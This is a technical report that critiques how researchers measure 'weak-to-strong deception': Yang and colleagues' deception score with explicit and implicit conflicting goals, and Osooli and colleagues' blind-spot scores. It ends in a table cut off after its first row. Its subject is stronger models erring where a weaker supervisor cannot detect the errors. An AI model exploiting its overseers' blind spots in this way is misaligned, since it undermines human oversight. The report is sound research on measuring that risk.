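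Researchers also can't reuse the 28% as a baseline in other experiments, because the figure varied from 23% to 32% across the 12 pairs and depends on how the student learns. Goel and colleagues used the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions. Plain fine-tuning leads to more copying, so it would probably give a higher figure.

Better labels should lower it. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a supervisor's internal activations which of its labels were right, and kept only the labels rated most likely to be right. On multiple-choice questions, 98% of the labels they kept from one supervisor were correct. Students trained on the kept labels were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from students trained on true labels in five of eight settings, and more accurate in one.

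The training method also affects how many of the teacher's errors a student copies. In speech recognition, *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026) reports that students trained with supervised fine-tuning reproduced nearly all the wrong words in their teacher's transcripts. Students trained with a reinforcement-learning method reproduced fewer as the transcripts got worse, because this method reinforces a wrong word only if the student produces it itself. The baseline therefore has to come from a reference student trained with the same method and labels as the student being tested.

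### Rates and shares

The figures so far are rates, which divide the errors in a region by the number of items in it. The published deception scores are shares, which divide the errors in a region by a total number of errors. For a share of all errors, the two are related by

share of errors in a region = error rate in the region × region's share of items / overall error rate

Goel and colleagues' overall accuracies give the approximate size of each region. On average the supervisor was right on 79.2% of the items, the ceiling model on 86.3%, and at least one of them on 89.2%.

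| Region | Items per 100 | Student's error rate | Errors per 100 items | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 76.3 | 2.8% | 2.1 | 13% |
| Only ceiling model right | 10.0 | 28.1% | 2.8 | 17% |
| Only supervisor right | 2.9 | 57.8% | 1.7 | 10% |
| Both wrong | 10.8 | 87.8% | 9.5 | 59% |

These estimates add up to 16.1 errors per 100 items, while the student's reported accuracy implies 17.5. The totals probably differ because the regions vary in size from task to task, which the averages don't reflect.

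Both the student and the ceiling model make most of their errors on hard items. About 76% of the student's errors fall where the supervisor is wrong, as do 79% of the ceiling model's, even though the ceiling model never trained on the supervisor's labels. The student's share alone therefore doesn't show that it misbehaves where the supervisor can't notice. Error rates within each region make the effect of weak-to-strong training easier to see, because the ceiling model's rate is zero in both regions where it is right, while the student's is 2.8% in one and 28.1% in the other.

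A share also depends on which errors researchers count. For students without a conflicting goal, Yang and colleagues count only errors on items that the ceiling model gets right. If "known" means "answered correctly", the averages above show that the supervisor is also wrong in 2.8 out of 4.9 such errors, or 57%. Those 2.8 errors are 17% of all the student's errors.

A region's share of a student's errors can rise even when the student gets no worse there. If further training removed all the errors where both models are right and changed nothing else, the share where only the ceiling model is right would rise from 17% to 20%. This makes the two blind-spot scores from Osooli and colleagues, 16.2% and 7.3%, hard to interpret. The first student's higher score could mean that it failed more often where its supervisor was unsure, that its supervisor was unsure on more items, or that the student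 made fewer errors elsewhere. Researchers need to correct shares for region size before comparing them.

Shares are still useful for estimating how many of a student's errors a supervisor would miss. Estimating this from error rates would also require the size of each region. The student's error rate is 58% where only the supervisor is right, but this region contains only a tenth of the student's errors. Rates in small regions are also imprecise. A test of 5,000 items would have about 145 in this region, so the rate from a single run would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

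### What is lost without confidence

Splitting items by whether the supervisor answered correctly puts signed confidences of 0.49 and 0.51 in different regions, so a small change in training can move an item this close to 0.5 from one region to another.

The supervisor and the ceiling model disagree on only about 13 items in 100, and retraining a model changes its predictions on 10 or 11. Many of the items where only one model is right, which matter most, might therefore have fallen in another region if the researchers had used the other half of the training data. Applying a confidence threshold to both models would remove many of these borderline items.

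Averaging several models could also make the regions more stable. Prastalo and Jablonka reduced disagreement between retrained classifiers by 40% to 54% by averaging models each trained on a different resample of the data. Averaging models trained on the same sample from different random starting points did not reliably help.

Ignoring the student's confidence also hides how serious its errors are. A signed confidence of 0.49 counts as the same error as one of 0.01, although the first may disappear with retraining and the second probably would not.

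### Similarity between the supervisor and the student

Goel and colleagues do use probabilities in a separate measure of how similar two models are, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It starts with the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities. Accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so CAPA then adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

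CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With two labels, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the average probabilities the models give to the correct label. If both averages are 0.9, chance agreement is 0.82, and an observed agreement of 0.91 gives a CAPA of 0.5. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they agree perfectly.

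CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that leaves out cases where both models are right. It divides the number of cases where both give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. By the estimates above, this measure would be about 50% for the student and its supervisor.

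Goel and colleagues measured the similarity (CAPA) between the supervisor and the strong model before weak-to-strong training, and compared it with the strong model's later gain in accuracy. The correlation was −0.85, so strong models gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was −0.35. Similarity then explains about 12% of the remaining variation in gains, compared with 72% of the variation before the adjustment.

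Even this may overstate the evidence, because CAPA varied mostly between tasks and little between pairs of models on the same task. The 180 runs are therefore closer to 15 independent comparisons. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that lower similarity causes larger gains. With two labels, CAPA's probabilities added little to a version that uses only right and wrong answers.

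CAPA could help researchers choose a supervisor before training, but it does not show where the student's errors will fall.

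## Scoring the errors that a conflicting goal adds

Training on a supervisor's labels already concentrates a student's errors where the supervisor fails, so counting those errors doesn't isolate the effect of a conflicting goal. Yang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) therefore trained two students on the same labels and gave only one of them a second goal. Their "conflict tax" is the set of items that this student gets wrong because of the second goal. Their deception score is the share of those items for which the strong model knows the answer and the supervisor does not.

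### The procedure

Yang and colleagues used the three sets of 4,000 harmlessness pairs mentioned earlier, which came from a collection called CAI-Harmless, and took five steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on the true labels of the first set to produce the supervisor, and the large model on the same labels to produce the ceiling model.
2. The supervisor labelled the second set.
3. They trained a fresh copy of the large model on the supervisor's labels alone. This is the reference student.
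4. They trained another fresh copy on the same labels together with a conflicting goal. This is the conflicted student.
5. They ran all four models on the third set. The confidences of the supervisor and the ceiling model sorted the items into four regions, and the two students' answers identified the lost items.

With SimPO and DPO, the student first learned to imitate the answers the supervisor had chosen, and then to prefer them over the rejected ones. When the supervisor's label was wrong, the student therefore practised writing the harmful answer before learning to prefer it.

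### The deception score

An item belongs to the conflict tax if the reference student gets it right and the conflicted student gets it wrong. In symbols, the deception score is

DS = |{x : M_ref(x) ≥ 0.5, M_con(x) < 0.5, x ∈ S_k ∩ W_uk}| / |{x : M_ref(x) ≥ 0.5, M_con(x) < 0.5}|

The vertical bars count the items in a set, and ∩ means that an item belongs to both regions.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
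| x | a test item |
| M_ref(x) | the reference student's signed confidence on x |
| M_con(x) | the conflicted student's signed confidence on x |
| S_k | strong-known items, where the ceiling model's signed confidence is at least T |
| W_uk | weak-unknown items, where the supervisor's signed confidence is below T |
| T | the confidence threshold, 0.75 in the main results |

Here is an invented test with 4,000 items:

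| | Both know | Only strong model knows | Only supervisor knows | Neither knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 1,600 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,100 | 4,000 |
| Reference student right | 1,500 | 700 | 220 | 580 | 3,000 |
| Of these, conflicted student wrong | 60 | 105 | 30 | 105 | 300 |
| Share of the conflict tax | 20% | 35% | 10% | 35% | 100% |
| Loss rate | 4% | 15% | 14% | 18% | 10% |

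The conflict tax is 300 items. Only the strong model knows the answers to 105 of them, so the deception score is 105/300 = 0.35.

The loss rates in the last row show the order in which the regions are affected, which can't be recovered from the score because many other orders are compatible with 0.35. Yang and colleagues expected a well-behaved student to lose accuracy first where neither model knows the answer and last where only the strong model does. In the example, the loss rate is highest where neither model knows, as expected. But the region where only the strong model knows comes second instead of last, with a loss rate almost four times that of the region both models know.

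The score also counts only losses. If the conflicted student got 100 items right that the reference student got wrong, its accuracy would rise from 67.5% to 70%, but the deception score would still be 0.35. These gains would be worth reporting because two separate training runs can disagree on some items even without a conflicting goal. Many gains would suggest that some of the losses also come from differences between the runs.

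The electricity-theft pair described earlier is a real example of a lost item. The reference student got it right with a signed confidence of 0.53, and the conflicted student got it wrong with 0.30. Only the strong model knows the answer, so the pair adds one to both the numerator and the denominator. If the reference student had scored 0.49, it would also have been wrong, and the pair would not have been counted in either.

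Yang and colleagues distinguish this measurement from studies of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Those studies usually compare two qualities of a model's answers, such as their style and how well they follow instructions. The deception score considers only one quality, harmlessness, and compares items the supervisor knows with items it does not.

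### The explicit conflict

Yang and colleagues used two kinds of conflicting goal. One, the explicit conflict, rewards the student for harmful predictions. It imitates a second supervisor who prefers harmful answers and encourages the student whenever it leans towards one.

For a reward model, write p for the student's signed confidence on a training pair and q for the supervisor's. The reference student minimises the cross-entropy between them:

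loss = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so the student learns to match the supervisor's probability. The explicit conflict adds a term whenever p is below 0.5:

extra loss = −α ln(1 − p)

The weight α is 0.5 in the main experiments. The extra loss is smallest at p = 0, so it pushes a student that already prefers the harmful answer further toward that answer.

Whether this push succeeds depends on the supervisor's confidence. When p is below 0.5, the combined loss is smallest at

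p = q / (1 + α) = q / 1.5

If the supervisor's confidence is 0.6, the minimum is at 0.4, so a student that starts with the wrong answer can settle there and stay wrong. If the supervisor's confidence is 0.9, the formula gives 0.6, which is outside the range where the extra loss applies, so training moves the student past 0.5 to the right answer and on towards 0.9. The threshold between these cases is a supervisor confidence of 0.75, because 0.75/1.5 = 0.5.

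This is the threshold that Yang and colleagues use to define what the supervisor knows. With α = 0.5, the explicit conflict can keep a student on the wrong answer only for training pairs that count as unknown to the supervisor. The calculation cannot predict a score, because it treats each pair separately while a real student uses the same parameters for all of them, and because Yang and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data. But it gives a reason to expect losses on supervisor-unknown items even if the student's only information about the supervisor is the labels it is fitting.

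In SimPO and DPO, the extra loss has a similar effect, but it works by training the student to prefer the worse answer, again at half weight and only on pairs the student currently gets wrong. If the supervisor's label is also wrong, the extra loss pushes in the same direction as the label, so the wrong label counts one and a half times. If the label is right, the two losses oppose each other, and with the SimPO settings that Yang and colleagues used, the right label's pull is always more than twice as strong. The explicit conflict therefore mainly reinforces the supervisor's mistakes, which all lie in the supervisor-unknown region because a wrong answer has a signed confidence below 0.5.

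### The implicit conflict

The implicit conflict is closer to how developers train chat assistants. Yang and colleagues added 4,000 pairs from HH-RLHF in which people had judged one answer more helpful, and trained the student on both goals with equal weight:

loss = average cross-entropy with the supervisor on 4,000 harmlessness pairs + average cross-entropy with the true labels on 4,000 helpfulness pairs

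A helpful answer to a harmful request is often harmful, so the goals conflict even though no term in this loss directly rewards a harmful answer. In the electricity-theft pair, the worse answer is a numbered list of methods, which training on helpfulness could easily favour.

Even so, losses could be concentrated where the supervisor is unsure simply because the student's preference for the better answer is weaker there. A reward-model student that matches a supervisor's confidence of 0.55 scores the better answer only 0.2 above the worse one, while a student that matches 0.9 scores it 2.2 above. If helpfulness training shifts both leads by 0.5 towards the worse answer, only the first student switches to preferring the worse answer. A similar effect is likely with SimPO and DPO, because some of the supervisor's labels are right and others wrong on the kind of pair it is unsure about, so they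 partly cancel out and leave the student with a small lead.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the conflicted student trains on twice as many pairs as the reference student, so the two differ in the amount of training as well as in their goals. A second reference student, trained on the supervisor's labels and 4,000 pairs unrelated to helpfulness or harmlessness, would separate the effect of the extra training from the effect of the conflicting goal.

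### Results with reward models

In the reward-model experiments, four sizes of GPT-2 supervised larger versions of GPT-2 and two OPT models (2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters). Most students, including some of the conflicted ones, were more accurate than their supervisors, which is the usual measure of whether weak-to-strong training has worked.

The deception scores were all around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 as the supervisor. Stronger students had higher scores under the same supervisor, and a stronger supervisor lowered the score for the same student.

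However, the scores are based on few test items. When the largest GPT-2 model, GPT-2-XL, was the supervisor, every model was more than 95% accurate. The conflicted student therefore got fewer than 200 of the 4,000 test items wrong, and the conflict tax is only part of those errors. If the tax were 100 items and the score 0.30, the standard error from the choice of test items alone would be almost 0.05. Yang and colleagues also ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

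They suggest that the students could tell what the supervisor knew, because they received its probabilities, and then gave up accuracy where it was unsure. The calculations above offer a simpler explanation. A student fitted to an unsure supervisor favors the correct answer only slightly, so the explicit conflict can trap it in the wrong answer on those pairs.

### Results with SimPO and DPO

Yang and colleagues then removed the probabilities. With SimPO and DPO, the student saw only the supervisor's preferred order, which is also what people usually provide. The main pattern remained. The paper gives exact SimPO scores for three students that GPT-2-XL supervised:

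| Student | Score, explicit conflict | Score, implicit conflict | Share of test items that only the strong model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 8% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.28 | 0.27 | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 17% |

Yang and colleagues treat any score above zero as evidence of deception, although the lowest score in the table, 0.10, is close to the 8% of test items in the region. Because the scores grow faster than the region, they conclude that a larger region explains only part of the increase and that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. Scores rise more steeply under the explicit conflict, which they regard as the most direct way to model competing goals. But the explicit score is lower than the implicit one for OPT-2.7B and about the same for OPT-6.7B, so rewarding harmful predictions directly did not always move more of the loss into this region.

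Mistral-7B is almost the same size as OPT-6.7B, yet its explicit score is twice as high. This suggests that the score depends more on a model's capability than on its number of parameters. Yang and colleagues tested this further with Llama 3 models, again using SimPO. The 70-billion-parameter version scored higher than the 8-billion-parameter one, and they read the comparison between Llama-3-8B and the newer Llama-3.1-8B as further evidence that capability matters more than size. But each model was run only once, so a difference between two models of the same size could also come from variation between runs. The Llama scores are also not directly comparable with the others, because the training was different. To fit the largest model on their hardware, Yang and colleagues trained all the Llama models with LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and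 they raised the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0003.

SimPO did not reliably produce weak-to-strong generalization. When the two smallest GPT-2 models supervised, the students failed to match their supervisors even without a conflict. Stronger supervisors helped, but students still did not consistently exceed them. Yang and colleagues define deception as the loss of something the student had first generalized well, so in the weakest pairings the reference student had less good generalization to lose, and more of its right answers may have been lucky.

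DPO also produced positive scores. Yang and colleagues trained for three passes through the data instead of one so that DPO would converge. The DPO students made more errors than the best SimPO students, with accuracies around 90% or less. The DPO students' known regions also depend on the constant of 50 discussed earlier.

Yang and colleagues take the SimPO and DPO results to mean that students may roughly perceive what a supervisor knows from the correctness of its labels alone. The experiments did not test this directly. A student could lose accuracy in the same places because the labels there are less reliable, even if it has no internal representation of the supervisor's knowledge. One way to check would be to train a classifier to predict the supervisor's confidence from the student's activations, and compare it with a classifier trained on the same model's activations from before training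 on the supervisor's labels.

Lang and colleagues nevertheless cite the result as a reason why their P(IK) classifier, which decides when a strong model can do without the supervisor's labels, might not stay reliable for much stronger future models.

### The honesty test

All these experiments concern harmlessness, but Yang and colleagues also ran a small test with honesty as the supervisor's goal and helpfulness as the conflicting one. The prompts were unanswerable questions. An honest model should decline them, but training on helpfulness encourages it to provide information anyway. GPT-4 had written the preferred answers and Llama-2-13B-Chat the others.

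The experiment used 400 pairs for training on true labels, 400 for the supervisor to label and 400 for testing, plus 2,000 helpfulness pairs for the conflicting goal. The supervisors and students were all GPT-2 models trained with SimPO. The deception scores were again positive.

This is weaker evidence than the main experiments. A student that is right on 90% of the 400 test items makes only 40 errors, so even if all of them belonged to the conflict tax, moving one item between regions would change the score by 0.025. The conflict was also much heavier, with five helpfulness pairs for every honesty pair instead of one. Because one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones, a student could pick the right answer by recognising GPT-4's style. A lost item might then reflect a change in the student's stylistic preference and have little to do with honesty.

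### Attempts to lower the score

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce deception, all under the implicit conflict. The first, which also tests whether wrong labels cause the pattern, was to remove every training pair on which the supervisor's signed confidence was below 0.75. This removes all the wrong labels. They also cut the helpfulness data to the same size. They left out the explicit conflict because they expected a student to make hardly any mistakes on the remaining pairs, so the extra loss would rarely apply.

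The scores did not clearly fall, so wrong labels in the training data cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues suggest that students may infer a supervisor's strengths and weaknesses from the mix of topics in the remaining pairs. But the filter also removed nearly all the harmlessness training on the kind of item the supervisor does not know. With little left to counter helpfulness training on those items, a student could start getting them wrong without inferring anything about the supervisor. Keeping the removed pairs but giving them true labels would test this. If the errors were still concentrated on those items, neither wrong nor missing labels could explain them.

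The second attempt kept all the pairs but gave less weight to those on which the supervisor was unsure. In the reward-model experiments, Yang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by

weight = |2q − 1|

where q is again the supervisor's signed confidence. The weight is 0 at a confidence of 0.5 and rises to 0.5 at 0.75. It is also 0.9 at a confidence of 0.05, so confidently wrong labels keep almost all their influence. This method had little effect on the scores.

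Bootstrapping worked better. The supervisor trained a model of intermediate strength, which then labelled the data for Mistral-7B. The conflicting goal appeared only in this last stage. Mistral-7B was more accurate than when the original supervisor trained it directly, and its deception scores were consistently lower but remained above zero. Yang and colleagues still used the original supervisor's confidence to draw the regions, so the improvement is not due to crediting a more knowledgeable supervisor with a larger known region. They suggest that the intermediate model knows some of the items the supervisor does not, which leaves fewer places for deception. Better labels on those items would also give the student a larger lead there, which would lower the score in the same way.

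### The absolute deception score

The deception score applies only when there is a conflicting goal. To look for what they call spontaneous deception, Yang and colleagues also calculated an absolute deception score for students trained on the supervisor's labels alone. The ceiling model takes the place of the reference student:

absolute score = |{x : M_ceil(x) ≥ 0.5, M_ref(x) < 0.5, x ∈ S_k ∩ W_uk}| / |{x : M_ceil(x) ≥ 0.5, M_ref(x) < 0.5}|

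M_ceil(x) is the ceiling model's signed confidence. The score is the share of items that only the strong model knows, out of all the items that the ceiling model gets right and the reference student gets wrong.

Most absolute scores were well above zero, and they rose with the gap between student and supervisor. They were lower than the scores of students with a conflicting goal, so Yang and colleagues conclude that conflict makes deception worse. To make the comparison fair, they also recalculated the scores under the implicit conflict, using the ceiling model as the reference.

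They acknowledge a second possible explanation for the rise. A stronger model knows more items, including more of those the supervisor labels wrongly. Wrong labels then make up a larger part of what the strong model knows, so a student that merely learns from them will make more of its errors on items the strong model knows. Because of this ambiguity, their main results compare two students trained on the same labels.

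There is a further problem, which would remain even with perfect labels. The ceiling model has two jobs in the absolute score: it decides which items count as strong-known, and it decides which of the student's errors count at all. The invented test makes the consequence visible. Its reference student makes 1,000 errors. Suppose the ceiling model is right on 3,400 of the 4,000 items, as follows:

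| | Both know | Only strong model knows | Only supervisor knows | Neither knows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference student wrong | 100 | 300 | 80 | 520 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling model right | 1,600 | 1,000 | 200 | 600 | 3,400 |
| Ceiling model right, reference student wrong | 100 | 300 | 30 | 170 | 600 |

The absolute score is 300/600 = 0.50. The denominator includes all 400 of the student's errors in the two regions that the strong model knows, because a ceiling model with a confidence of at least 0.75 is always right. It includes only 200 of the student's 600 errors in the other two regions.

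The absolute score depends on the ceiling model's confidence, even when the student's answers and the supervisor's labels stay the same. Suppose the ceiling model gives the same answers, but every difference between its two scores doubles. A confidence of 0.64 becomes 0.76, which moves the item into the strong-known region. If 100 of the 170 errors in the "Neither knows" column move in this way, the absolute score rises to 400/600, or 0.67. If the ceiling model were confident enough for all its right answers to pass the threshold, the score would reach 470/600, or 0.78. If its confidence were too low for any answer to pass, the score would be 0.

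Stronger models may well be more confident on this data, partly because they know more and partly because of how training scales their scores. Either effect would raise the absolute score, so its rise with student strength is weak evidence of spontaneous deception. Reporting the ceiling model's confidence on the items it gets right would help readers judge how much of the rise comes from greater confidence.

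The main deception score is less exposed, because the reference student decides which items count as lost. But the ceiling model still determines which of those items fall in the strong-known region. In the invented test, if the ceiling model is right on 60 of the 105 lost items that neither model knows, greater confidence could move those 60 into that region and raise the deception score from 0.35 to 165/300, or 0.55. The other 45 would stay where they are, because the ceiling model must get an item right to count as knowing it.

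## Scoring confident errors where the supervisor is unsure

The deception score from the last section needs four trained models: a supervisor, a ceiling model and two students. Osooli and colleagues proposed two scores that need only a supervisor and one student, so researchers can use them when there is no conflicting goal. But without a reference student, the scores can't show whether the student would have made the same errors after different training.

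### The two scores

Both scores are shares of the student's errors. Blind-spot deception is the share that are confident and fall in the supervisor's uncertainty band:

blind-spot = |{x : M_stu(x) < 0.5 − τ, |M_sup(x) − 0.5| < τ}| / |{x : M_stu(x) < 0.5}|

Broad deception is the share that are confident and fall anywhere the supervisor is not confidently right:

broad = |{x : M_stu(x) < 0.5 − τ, M_sup(x) < 0.5 + τ}| / |{x : M_stu(x) < 0.5}|

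M_stu(x) and M_sup(x) are the student's and the supervisor's signed confidence on item x, and τ is half the width of the band. With τ = 0.25, a student's error is confident if its signed confidence is below 0.25, and the band runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Here is an invented test with ten items:

| Item | Supervisor | Student | Student's answer | Counts as blind-spot | Counts as broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
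| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | right | no | no |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.15 | confidently wrong | no | no |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.12 | confidently wrong | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.70 | right | no | no |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | confidently wrong | yes | yes |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | slightly wrong | no | no |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.05 | confidently wrong | no | yes |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.60 | right | no | no |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.90 | right | no | no |
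| 10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | right | no | no |

The student makes five errors. Items 3 and 5 count towards blind-spot deception, so its score is 2/5 = 0.40. Broad deception also counts item 7, where the supervisor is confidently wrong too, so its score is 3/5 = 0.60. Item 2 counts towards neither score because the supervisor is confidently right and could catch the error. Item 6 is in the band, but the student's error is too slight to count.

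### Eight training settings

In the experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct supervised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Osooli and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from each of two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. In both, the better answer is the safer one. They used 5,000 pairs from each dataset to train the supervisor on human labels, had the supervisor relabel another 5,000 for the student, and kept the last 5,000 for testing.

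They trained each model in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred answers and by reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward model. Across two datasets, this gives eight settings. The results are averages over three random seeds.

The table gives the blind-spot scores at τ = 0.25. The last column is each score multiplied by the number of errors, which shows roughly how many pairs the score is based on.

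| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Student's errors in 5,000 pairs | Blind-spot score | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 2,494 | 0.002 | 5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | RL | 2,513 | 0.019 | 48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | SFT | 2,498 | 0.006 | 15 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RL | RL | 2,339 | 0.457 | 1,069 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | SFT | 2,491 | 0.023 | 57 |
| HH-RLHF | SFT | RL | 2,802 | 0.162 | 454 |
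| HH-RLHF | RL | SFT | 2,500 | 0.040 | 100 |
| HH-RLHF | RL | RL | 2,722 | 0.073 | 199 |

On both datasets, the students trained with RL scored higher than those trained with SFT. With an RL student, the RL supervisor gave the higher score on PKU-SafeRLHF but the lower one on HH-RLHF. Osooli and colleagues conclude that the supervisor's training changes where its blind spots lie. They found the same top scorers at every other value of τ they tried.

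### Preferences close to chance

The error counts are a reason for caution. A student that guessed would get about 2,500 of the 5,000 pairs wrong, give or take 35. Five of the eight students are within 13 errors of that number. One did somewhat better than guessing, and the two RL students on HH-RLHF did clearly worse, with 2,802 and 2,722 errors.

The students may still be able to tell a safe answer from a harmful one. Their signed confidence compares the average log-probabilities of two ready-made answers, and both training methods affect that comparison only as a side effect. SFT makes the preferred answer more probable without showing the model the rejected one, and RL rewards answers that the model writes itself. Yang and colleagues used the same formula for their language models, but they trained most of them with SimPO, which optimizes this comparison directly.

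Other models trained on preferences have the same weakness. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) tested how often such models give the preferred answer the higher probability. Most did so less than 60% of the time on common datasets, including HH-RLHF. On AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, four widely used models scored 53% or 54% when answers were compared by average log-probability per token, and 40% to 42% when compared by total log-probability. Fine-tuning pretrained models on the preferred answers barely helped, which Chen and colleagues find unsurprising because it doesn't show the model how the two answers compare.

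They also warn against treating this ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training it rises with the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's own answers, but once the model has moved far from its starting point, the two move in opposite directions. So a confident error in Osooli and colleagues' experiments means that the student assigns a much higher per-token probability to a harmful text than to a safe one, not that it would write the harmful text if asked.

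A simple control would be to score the 8B model before it trains on any of the supervisor's labels. If its blind-spot score were already close to the SFT students' scores, we could learn little about weak-to-strong training from those scores.

### The risk bound

Osooli and colleagues also wanted to know which properties of the two models go with a high score. They started from a bound on the student's average squared error:

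student's error ≤ (√(supervisor's error) + √misfit)²

Misfit is the average squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predicted rewards. The bound is a version of the triangle inequality: the distance from the truth to the student can't be more than the distance from the truth to the supervisor plus the distance from the supervisor to the student. They then split both parts into measurable terms:

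supervisor's error = bias² + supervisor's variance + variance of the true reward − 2 × covariance of the true reward and the supervisor's

misfit = relative bias² + student's variance + supervisor's variance − 2 × covariance of the student's reward and the supervisor's

Bias is the difference between two averages. Variance measures how widely one set of values spreads around its average, and covariance measures how much two sets of values rise and fall together. For the SFT student with an SFT supervisor on PKU-SafeRLHF, the supervisor's error is 0.0304 and the misfit is 0.0030. The bound is the square of the sum of their square roots, (0.174 + 0.055)² = 0.053.

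The bound takes the worst case for every disagreement. If a student corrected all the supervisor's mistakes, its own error would be 0, but the misfit would equal the supervisor's error and the bound would be four times that error. In the theory of weak-to-strong generalization, the improvement can come from disagreement with the supervisor. Xu and colleagues show that the expected misfit characterises the gap between the student's error and the supervisor's, and Li and Cai prove that agreement alone cannot show how useful a supervisor is to a student. The same triangle inequality also gives a lower limit on the student's error. For the setting with the highest blind-spot score, the lower and upper limits are 0.006 and 0.194, which leaves the student's error almost undetermined.

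A more serious problem is that the "true reward" in the experiments is the supervisor's own confidence in the answer that people preferred. The paper defines the true reward as 1 for the better answer and 0 for the worse one, but models trained with SFT have no reward output, so Osooli and colleagues substitute signed confidence in every setting. If the supervisor gives the better answer a probability of only 0.1, the "true reward" for that pair is 0.1.

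Measured against a true reward of 1, a student whose signed confidence averages 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25 plus the variance of that confidence. All eight reported upper bounds are below 0.25, so they limit how far the student strays from the supervisor's confidence, but not from human judgement. This includes the two nearly equal bounds of 0.174 and 0.170 mentioned at the start of this report.

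### A check on the supervisor's labels

The paper does not report how accurate the supervisor's labels are, but the substitutes can be used to check them. To label each pair, Osooli and colleagues showed the supervisor both answers in a fixed template and asked it to choose one, rather than using its log-probabilities. The pair's "true reward" is the supervisor's confidence in the answer people preferred, and its predicted reward is the supervisor's confidence in the answer it chose. The two numbers are equal if the supervisor chose the answer people preferred, and otherwise they add up to 1.

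If the supervisor's labels always matched the human ones, the covariance of the two rewards would equal their variance. In the published table, the covariance is between −3% and 4% of the variance in all eight settings. Labels that match the human ones only about half the time would produce this result, but so would a calculation error, such as comparing values from different pairs. If the labels were close to random, the students could learn almost nothing from them about harmlessness, and their scores are weak evidence about supervision of any kind.

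A supplementary table replaces each confidence with 1 if it favours the answer in question and 0 if it does not. The variance is then p(1 − p), where p is the share of ones. The supervisor's variances of 0.2499 to 0.2500 put p between 49% and 51%, so its log-probabilities favoured the answer it had chosen only about half the time. The table may contain an error, because it also lists a variance of 0.255 for the "true reward", and a variable that is always 0 or 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. If the supervisor's variances are right, the uncertainty band does not mark the pairs on which its labels are unreliable. Its answer when prompted might be firm for a pair inside the band, or unsure for a pair outside it.

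### Student variance as a warning sign

Osooli and colleagues' main finding is that blind-spot deception rises with the variance of the student's confidence. They ranked the eight settings by variance and by score and compared the two orders. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with the score was 0.929 for the student's variance, 0.833 for the risk bound and 0.595 for the covariance of student and supervisor.

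One setting has by far the highest variance and the highest score. Without it, the correlation for variance is still 0.893, but the correlation for the risk bound rises to 0.857, so variance is only a slightly better predictor across the remaining seven settings.

The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for the main correlation, calculated as if the eight settings were independent observations, even though each supervisor design appears in two settings and each dataset in four. Much of the correlation also comes from two simple differences. RL students have higher variances and scores than SFT students on the same dataset, and three of the four training combinations have higher variances and scores on HH-RLHF than on PKU-SafeRLHF.

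Comparing only students with the same training on the same dataset leaves four comparisons. In three of them, the student with the higher variance has the lower score. Two of those three are weak evidence because they involve SFT students whose variances differ by less than 2%. The two comparisons between RL students point in opposite directions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the variance rises from 0.016 to 0.088 and the score from 0.019 to 0.457. On HH-RLHF, the variance rises from 0.041 to 0.050 while the score falls from 0.162 to 0.073. Osooli and colleagues point out the HH-RLHF result and conclude that variance alone does not explain the score.

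### How much of the link is built in

A correlation is also to be expected because an error counts only if the student's signed confidence is below 0.25, and a student whose confidences are widely spread has more values that far from 0.5. This would produce a correlation even if the supervisor's uncertainty did not influence the student.

This explanation depends on what the variance measures. The paper describes three trials per prompt, in which the supervisor relabels the same pair, and three values would give only a rough estimate of variance. But a pair's human label and a fixed supervisor's confidence in it stay the same across trials, so the variance of the "true reward" would be zero. In the table, it is 0.015 to 0.050, almost the same as the supervisor's own variance. The published variances must therefore come mostly from differences between pairs.

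We can estimate how much the spread of a student's signed confidences would explain on its own. Suppose they follow a bell curve centred on 0.5. Then half the student's answers are wrong, which is roughly true here, and the variance determines what share of those errors fall below 0.25. The table compares this prediction, which uses no information about the supervisor, with the published broad scores.

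| Dataset | Supervisor | Student | Student's variance | Predicted share of errors that are confident | Broad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | SFT | SFT | 0.0138 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
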